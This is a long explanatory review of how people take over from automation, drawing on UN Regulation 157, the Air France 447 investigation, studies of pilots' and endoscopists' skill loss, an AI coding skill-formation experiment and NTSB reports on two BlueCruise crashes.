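There is no upper limit on how long a person can take to notice that they need to take over. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not realise that their ship had lost its satellite position until it was too late to avoid running aground. In a car, even one long glance away can use up all the available time. Some drivers in Volvo's first experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 289 metres in eight seconds.

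Laboratory results can make the lack of an alert look like a small problem. In studies that compared the two conditions directly, drivers without an alert were only 0.58 seconds slower to take over than drivers with one. When Zhang and colleagues compared averages across all the studies, drivers without an alert were slightly faster, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75. This is probably because the studies without alerts tended to use Level 2 automation, where the driver was already supposed to be watching the road.

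Some of the Volvo drivers watched the obstacle approach and waited for the car to avoid it. Anyone who waited until the collision would have no takeover time to include in an average. Researchers studying silent failures therefore need to report how many people never responded, as well as how quickly the others did.

### What the rules require of Level 3 cars

A driver using a Level 3 system may look away, so the rules have to allow for a driver who responds slowly or not at all. The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

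The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, and *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes them as mainly an aid for traffic jams. An amendment that came into force in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Drivers can use the systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

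A handover under these rules goes like this:

1. The car detects that it will need the driver. If it knows about the event in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before getting there. If the event is unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. It shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver was watching a film or reading on the car's own screen, the screen stops showing it.
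3. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally should not stop unless something is in the way.
4. After four seconds at most, the warning becomes stronger and must include something the driver can feel.
5. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting this, but it can start immediately after a severe failure.

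While the car waits for the driver to take over, it must continue to avoid collisions and brake hard in an emergency. A driver who needs 15 seconds instead of ten can still take over during the minimal risk manoeuvre.

Suppose a car holds 130 km/h for ten seconds after a takeover request and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's upper limit for normal minimal risk manoeuvres. It takes another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop, so it travels about 524 metres in total after the request. At 60 km/h the total is about 201 metres. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so a system that works above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

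The car must also check that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and it must request a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. This check would detect a sleeping driver but not one absorbed in a film.

When a driver takes the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive before it ends the takeover request. Looking mainly at the road ahead or checking the mirrors, for example, counts as being attentive. Drivers can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. These checks are better than a sensor that detects only hands, but a driver can look at the road for a second without understanding what is on it.

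The regulation requires the system to "recognise all situations" in which it must hand back control. Manufacturers have to declare the types of situation, and the car must continually check itself for faults. But a legal requirement can't guarantee that the car will recognise a situation nobody anticipated. If it doesn't, a driver who is legally reading is even less likely to catch the mistake than a Level 2 driver. The rules deal well with drivers who are slow to take over, but their protection against silent failures depends on how well the system detects its own limits.

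According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party considered proposals in January 2026 to amend this and ten other vehicle regulations, as part of work on whether existing rules suit automated driving systems.

### Air France 447

An aircraft can't pull over and stop while its pilots work out what has happened. Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents.

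At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge of the Airbus A330. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other was 37 and had more than twice as many. They were at 35,000 feet, in cloud and slight turbulence, and had just turned a little to the left, probably to avoid bad weather on the radar.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot switched itself off and an alarm sounded. The automatic thrust control disconnected too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers had rejected the conflicting readings. The flight controls changed to a backup mode called "alternate law", which lacks the usual protection against stalling.

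An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot must lower the nose to recover. At high altitude, the normal angle is very close to the angle that sets off the stall warning.

The pilot flying said "I have the controls". By the usual definition of takeover time, this was a quick takeover. The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, and he made large movements to level it while also pulling the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly, and the other pilot asked what it was.

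The speed on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot said they had lost the speeds. He began reading out the messages on the central display, which listed the systems that had changed or stopped working but did not identify the cause. Meanwhile, the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

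The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came back and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and continued to pull the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. By this time the other pilot was trying to call the captain back.

The captain returned just over a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was back near 35,000 feet but dropping at about 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose up. His colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything. None of the three identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

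The flight lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots had much less time to save it. In less than a minute, the aircraft left the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly normally. The BEA thought that by about 2:12 UTC, only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered it. In the first seconds, though, the pilots did not need to do much. In earlier incidents with faulty speed readings, crews had stayed close to their flight paths, and the investigators considered brief stall warnings in such cases harmless as long as speed, pitch and thrust stayed steady.

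### Why they did not recognise the stall

The BEA's investigators found several possible reasons why two airline pilots ignored a stall warning for nearly a minute, though they could only infer what the pilots were thinking.

Other sounds competed with the stall warning. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. No visual display specifically confirmed that the aircraft was near a stall, and the pilots had no gauge showing the angle at which the wings met the air.

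They may also have thought the warning was false. Almost all the crews who heard stall warnings in similar incidents had found them surprising and irrelevant. The A330's flight controls prevent a stall in their normal mode, and the pilot flying may not have understood that this protection was gone.

Other signs were misleading. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only when it approaches a stall, but the pilots' training had also associated shaking with flying too fast. The pilot flying said he had the impression they had speed, and he tried to use the air brakes. The flight director had disappeared from his display and come back, and at times it indicated he should raise the nose.

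The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on a sensor whose readings the computers rejected when the measured speed was below 60 knots. The aircraft was stalled so deeply that its speed fell below this limit, so the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

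An alarm can help a person notice a problem but still leave them to work out everything else. This handover was announced in the sense that the pilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had no time to prepare and received no message that the speed readings were unreliable.

### Surprise, lost awareness or lack of practice?

Startle is an immediate physical and emotional reaction to something sudden. Surprise can last longer, until the person finds an explanation that fits. The BEA thought the crew's reaction to the disconnection, which it called the "startle effect", helped explain the first excessive pull on the controls, but did not think it explained why the pilot kept pulling. Possible reasons for that include his attention to the roll, the confusing displays, and his wish, expressed before the emergency, to climb out of the cloud.

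Loss of awareness clearly played a part, but it is less clear that the autopilot had caused it before disconnecting. Until then the pilots were alert, discussing the weather and adjusting their course. Most of what they failed to understand happened after the autopilot disconnected. The less experienced pilot was struggling with the controls while his colleague tried to diagnose the fault, and for crucial seconds neither of them was properly monitoring the climb. The design of the control sticks added to the difficulty, because neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his.

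The pilots also lacked relevant practice. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The pilot flying may have been following a remembered procedure for a stall warning just after take-off, which called for full thrust and a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees. At high altitude, the engines didn't have enough spare power for this to work. The pilots had mostly never acquired the skills they needed, rather than losing them through disuse.

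None of these explanations is enough alone. Other crews had faced the same surprise with much the same training and had not lost control. They too had often dismissed the stall warning, and none of the crews the BEA studied had carried out the emergency procedure for unreliable speed. Flight 447 differed in its sustained climb during the first minute. Startle may have triggered the climb, poor knowledge of high-altitude flight made the danger harder to recognise, and the breakdown in teamwork allowed the climb to continue.

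The BEA concluded that the safety model was at fault because designers and regulators had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. But a crew that doesn't understand what is happening may be unable to steady the aircraft, and the aircraft's movements then make the problem harder to diagnose. The investigators wrote that a crew can suffer a "momentary but profound loss of comprehension". They recommended regular training in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring a gauge that shows the wings' angle to the oncoming air.

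Critics have also examined what the companies and regulators knew before the flight. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* pointed out that Airbus and Air France knew about problems with the speed probes. Air France had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash, and the European regulator had studied the icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. The BEA reported these facts too, and criticised how the industry had learned from earlier incidents. But five of the six events in its summary of the accident concern what the crew did or failed to do.

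The difference is mainly about which part of the accident was easiest to prevent. Better probes would have made this handover less likely, while better training and displays would have given the crew a better chance of surviving it. The industry had accepted the known fault in the probes because it relied on the emergency procedure, which crews were not using.

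## Do supervisors lose the skills they need to take over?

Supervisors probably lose some of these skills, but showing that they lack a skill is much easier than showing that they lost it because of automation. The co-pilots of Air France 447, for example, had mostly never learned the skills they needed. A refresher course may restore a faded skill, but someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning. This is why Bainbridge worried about later generations of operators.

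How much skill supervisors lose also depends on the kind of skill. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising that something was wrong. A supervisor who takes over from a failing system needs these mental skills first.

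### What airline pilots keep

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of their work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

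The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well. On the arrival and the approach, they were not significantly worse at keeping to their course, height and speed when they flew manually, although small differences would be hard to detect with 16 pilots. They had more trouble with partial automation when they abandoned the landing and climbed away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with the flight director off and while controlling thrust by hand.

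Navigation went much worse. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old radio equipment, but only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum height. They mostly went wrong by failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks that the flight computer normally does for them.

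The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them:

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who found the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

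The pilots easily noticed a problem but had difficulty responding correctly. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed problem, and one set it off 13 times.

Casner and colleagues conclude that mental skills fade when automation replaces them. They may be right, but they tested each pilot only once, so nobody knows how well the same pilots would have done before their years with automation. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better than the others, which counts against the idea that they only lacked practice. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover just a few familiar failures.

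The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers take this as a sign that pilots who stop following the automation's work lose the ability to do that work themselves. But a pilot who was distracted that afternoon would also make more errors, without having lost any skill.

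*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises two other studies that are less reassuring about pilots' manual flying skills. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found in simulator tests that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

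These results are compatible with Casner's. His team counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, so a pilot could become noticeably less precise without the count changing. They also describe some "rustiness". But neither of the other two studies, as Gan and Gan describe them, assigned pilots to practise more or less, so pilots who fly well by hand may have chosen to do it more often.

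### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 and from then on used it on some days but not others.

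The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many of these examinations in the second period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they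 had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The fall was also larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. The doctors may have become less careful even with the AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already made the participating doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

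Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for almost 28 years on average and still worked without AI on many days, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the program to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that the researchers cite, doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. Doctors could break a habit like that much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

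In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who use AI redirect their effort, for instance from spotting growths to exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They write that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study did not measure where the doctors' effort went. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists time trends, changes in the patients and the season as other possible explanations for the study's results. Three of the study's authors replied to the letters and called their work "hypothesis-generating".

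Two other studies found no decline:

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19, all experienced | On days when the AI was off, in the first months after its introduction | Adenomas: fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53, no beginners | In rooms without AI, over three years | Adenomas: no decline |
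| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced | After the researchers had taken the AI away | Polyps of 5 mm or more: 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed each doctor before, during and after a period with AI, over 5,013 examinations. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI period, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. The odds fell by 31% in the Polish study, so a decline that large looks unlikely in Norway. But the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, and doctors might become worse at finding small growths first.

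Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and last only while doctors are using AI for some of their patients. That would explain the difference between Poland and Norway, but it is harder to reconcile with the Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025). The centre in that study also used AI in some rooms and not in others at the same time, yet the better doctors kept improving even without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it reassuring but notes that it covered a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss.

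### Skills that never form

All the doctors in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas before they had AI. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may never learn to search as carefully as good endoscopists do.

Researchers can test this more easily than fading, because they can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment with 52 software developers who used Python at least once a week. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

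The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. If AI use had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs when supervising an AI that writes it. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

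Shen and Tamkin think that the developers without AI learned from their mistakes. The typical developer in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, compared with one error in the group with AI. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
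| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The first three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. This is encouraging, but the groups are tiny and the developers chose how they worked. Someone who asks good questions about concepts may learn faster anyway. To find out whether a way of working itself helps, researchers would have to assign it at random.

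The developers also took the quiz straight after the two tasks, having spent at most 35 minutes on a library they did not need to learn for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether the lower scorers would later miss more errors in AI-written code, or how much either group remembered a month later. They expect that tools needing less human participation than a chat assistant would reduce learning further.

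A larger experiment had a similar result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews this experiment, which involved about 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Those who could use a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than students without AI on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. So AI can also help people build a skill, at least when they still do the task themselves.

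### When letting skill go looks sensible

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a model of why an organisation might choose not to pay for enough practice to keep its staff skilled. In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. The checker sometimes breaks down, and people then have to find the errors alone.

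The model uses signal detection theory, which also explained why people miss rare targets. The number *d′* measures how clearly faulty work stands out from sound work, in standard deviations. Each source of evidence adds to its square:

```
d′ squared          =  untrained ability + trained skill + checker
share of errors     =  Φ( d′ − 1.645 )
that they detect

Φ      = the cumulative normal distribution
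1.645  = the cut-off that keeps false alarms at 5%
```

Suppose untrained ability contributes 0.25 units of skill, training adds 0.48, and a weak checker adds 2.25. Staff then detect 53% of errors, and one more unit of skill would raise that to 64%. With a strong checker that adds 16, they detect 99.3%, and the extra unit would raise that only to 99.5%. Training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with a strong checker has much less reason to pay for it.

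Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would keep if it minimised its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors:

| Checker adds | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether, and its staff become not much better at detecting errors than untrained people, who would detect 12.6% of them. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it is cheaper, not because anyone is complacent.

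These simulated results depend on the assumptions that skill fades without practice and takes time to rebuild. They also depend on the checker and the people being substitutes, so that a better checker makes human skill less useful while it works. If a tool instead made expert judgement more valuable, for example by finding evidence that only an expert could interpret, the organisation might keep more skill. The last column shows the worst moment, just after the checker has worked for a long time. Because retraining starts at once, the gap between the best and worst checkers shrinks from more than 50 points to about six after ten periods.

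The organisation with the best checker also misses fewer errors overall than the one with the weakest (8.8% compared with 15.0%), even though its checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time. So the model supports the weaker claim that people recover less well from the failures of a better system, but in this example it counts against the claim that a better system does more harm in total. The result could differ if errors were more common or more serious during breakdowns.

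Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed. Staff who know can slow down, suspend the service or accept more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase detection at the worst moment from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the checker failed silently, staff would carry on as if it were still working.

Retraining after a failure may come too late for the first decisions. Suppose staff need one unit of skill, lose 10% of their skill each period, and cannot benefit from new training until the fourth period after the failure. They must make the first four decisions with the skill they already have. To still have one unit at the fourth decision, they need 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37 units, when the failure occurs.

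### Rules that require practice

Some regulators do not leave this choice to the organisation. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for airline pilots and for the operators of nuclear reactors:

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the last 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter |
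| If an operator falls short | – | 40 hours of supervised work before resuming |
| Testing and abnormal events | – | An operating test every year, and yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed |

The dashes mean only that this rule for pilots does not cover the point, since airlines also train and test their pilots regularly. Three landings in 90 days give a pilot practice in manual control, which Casner's team found to be the more durable part of the skill, but little practice in working out why two instruments disagree. A reactor operator could also spend every required shift watching a plant run normally, so the yearly practice of abnormal events probably does more to preserve diagnostic skill than the shifts do.

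The landings and the shifts don't show how much work people do without automation. In January 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give their pilots more manual flying. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was poorly placed to determine how often they did it. In Casner's small sample, 11 of 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but at least nine of those 11 kept following the flight director, which still calculated what they should do.

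## What do crashes and road studies show about drivers who supervise?

Unlike most volunteers in the experiments, car owners can use the same system for years, and a failure they miss can kill someone. Two crashes in 2024 give an unusually close view of such drivers because cameras in the cars were tracking their eyes.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the fullest account of two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways as long as they keep watching the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collision. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

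### San Antonio: a glance restarts the clock

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane ahead of him. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. That may be why the Honda had stopped, but investigators could not establish the reason.

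A woman driving ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda and changed lanes quickly to avoid it. She saw the Ford hit it in her mirror, between 5 and 15 seconds later by her estimates. Her car had not blocked the Ford driver's view of the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds.

He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. This is where he looked in the last five seconds:

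| Where he looked | For how long | Effect on the car's alert timer |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | Counted up |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | Went back to zero |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | Counted up |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | Went back to zero |
| Screen | 1.0 second | Counted up |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | Went back to zero |

BlueCruise warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds straight, and a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the count. In principle, a driver could look away 96% of the time and never get a warning. The software classed the driver in the table as attentive for all five seconds shown.

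Earlier he had looked away for longer, and the car had warned him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. At the second warning, the Honda was in view about 880 feet ahead. Each warning made him look up, but not for long enough to see what was there. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

Each of his last three looks at the screen stayed within the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car screens. Together they were dangerous because he looked at the road only very briefly between them. Brief looks at the road are also least useful when hazards are rare. In a laboratory study that the investigators cite, people who saw short clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard.

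The NTSB blamed the distraction on overreliance on the automation. This is an inference, since the driver declined an interview with its investigators, and people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. But a person steering a car at 75 mph would probably drift out of the lane if he looked away for four seconds in every five. Not knowing the system is an unlikely explanation, because he had owned the car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand what BlueCruise could do.

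### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on a motorway in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit to 45 mph. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and killed the drivers of both stopped cars. One was standing in the road, and the other was getting out of his car.

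A Hyundai Genesis travelling ahead of the Ford in the same lane swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Investigators could not tell whether the Genesis had blocked the Ford driver's view until it swerved, because the Ford's main recorder kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. With a clear view, she would have had about five seconds to see the Elantra at her speed, and nearly eight at the speed limit.

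According to the monitoring system, she was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. A photograph it took two seconds before the impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. The system classed him as watching the road both times. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

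The driver had received a warning 26 seconds before the crash for looking away. The NTSB thinks she was probably holding the phone where it would not set off another warning. If so, the monitoring changed where she held her phone without making her watch the road.

This crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio. Investigators estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Tests also found cannabis in her blood. A drunk driver doing 27 mph over the limit could easily have hit the Elantra without BlueCruise. The automation may have made it easier for her to use a phone, but we can't tell from one crash how much difference that made.

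BlueCruise made the speeding easier. The car had a feature that could adjust its cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without that feature or set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB named this design as a contributing cause.

### Why the cars did not brake

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both Fords. It brakes only when the radar and camera data together indicate with high confidence that something is in the way. In Philadelphia, the car registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact, but with a confidence of 0 out of 5, and braking required a 5. The computer called for a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

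At speeds above 65 mph, the cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise is designed not to slow down for objects that its sensors have never detected moving. Radar can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge on a fast road is also dangerous. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system, but does not mention that it ignores these objects above 65 mph.

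A driver might therefore watch the car slow down smoothly behind moving traffic thousands of times and never find out that it would not do the same for a parked car. The Boeing 777 in the Asiana crash was similar, because its automatic throttle had an exception that pilots rarely met. The Ford also gives the driver no warning when it fails.

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. But from September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. They will also have to brake at higher speeds, though the standard does not specify how much.

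Even late braking can save lives. In the NTSB's example, a car doing 74 mph that starts to brake 146 feet from an obstacle hits it at about 39 mph, which cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Automatic braking would provide this protection however little attention the driver was paying.

### How drivers change with use

The NTSB summarises several studies in which researchers put cameras in ordinary people's cars. The studies found that drivers use phones and car screens more with Level 2 automation than when driving by hand, and look away from the road for longer. But people tend to switch the automation on when the road is easy, and they might look away more on easy roads anyway.

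Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan of the IIHS and colleagues there and at MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month. At the end of the month, drivers whose car could steer itself within the lane were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. The sample was small, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road, so the study is better evidence that disengagement increased than of how much it increased.

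In a later study by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues, drivers used a system that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. On average, the system gave a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles. It detected hands by the force on the steering wheel, so it may sometimes have missed a hand resting lightly. Even so, drivers are likely to come to see a warning every few minutes as routine.

Reagan and colleagues came closer to testing Ann Carlson's claim in a 2025 study that compared earlier and later versions of one carmaker's system. The later versions could steer for longer without interruption, and drivers using them did considerably more things unrelated to driving. This fits her claim but does not establish that those drivers missed more failures.

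Mueller and two colleagues surveyed owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported more activities other than driving. Owners of all three makes thought it was safer to do such things with the system on than when driving by hand.

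Drivers could be right that reading a message is safer while the car is steering itself. But if the automation leads them to read ten messages instead of one, their total risk may still rise.

### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

The best-known comparison of crash rates comes from the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims. They studied Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, some with partial automation and some without. Cars with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles (8% fewer for the Nissans and 13% fewer for the BMWs), but the researchers detected no further reduction in cars that also had partial automation (IIHS, 2024).

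Most insurance claims come from low-speed collisions, where these systems are seldom on, so a benefit on motorways might not have shown up in total claims. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for one in police records from 17 states. She counted only crashes in which a car hit the one in front or drifted out of its lane, which partial automation might prevent, and separated motorways from slower roads.

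In the Nissan results, Rogues with automatic braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. The difference was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few people would use partial automation because the Nissan system steers at those speeds only when it is following another car. Something else about the cars or their owners must have accounted for at least some of the difference.

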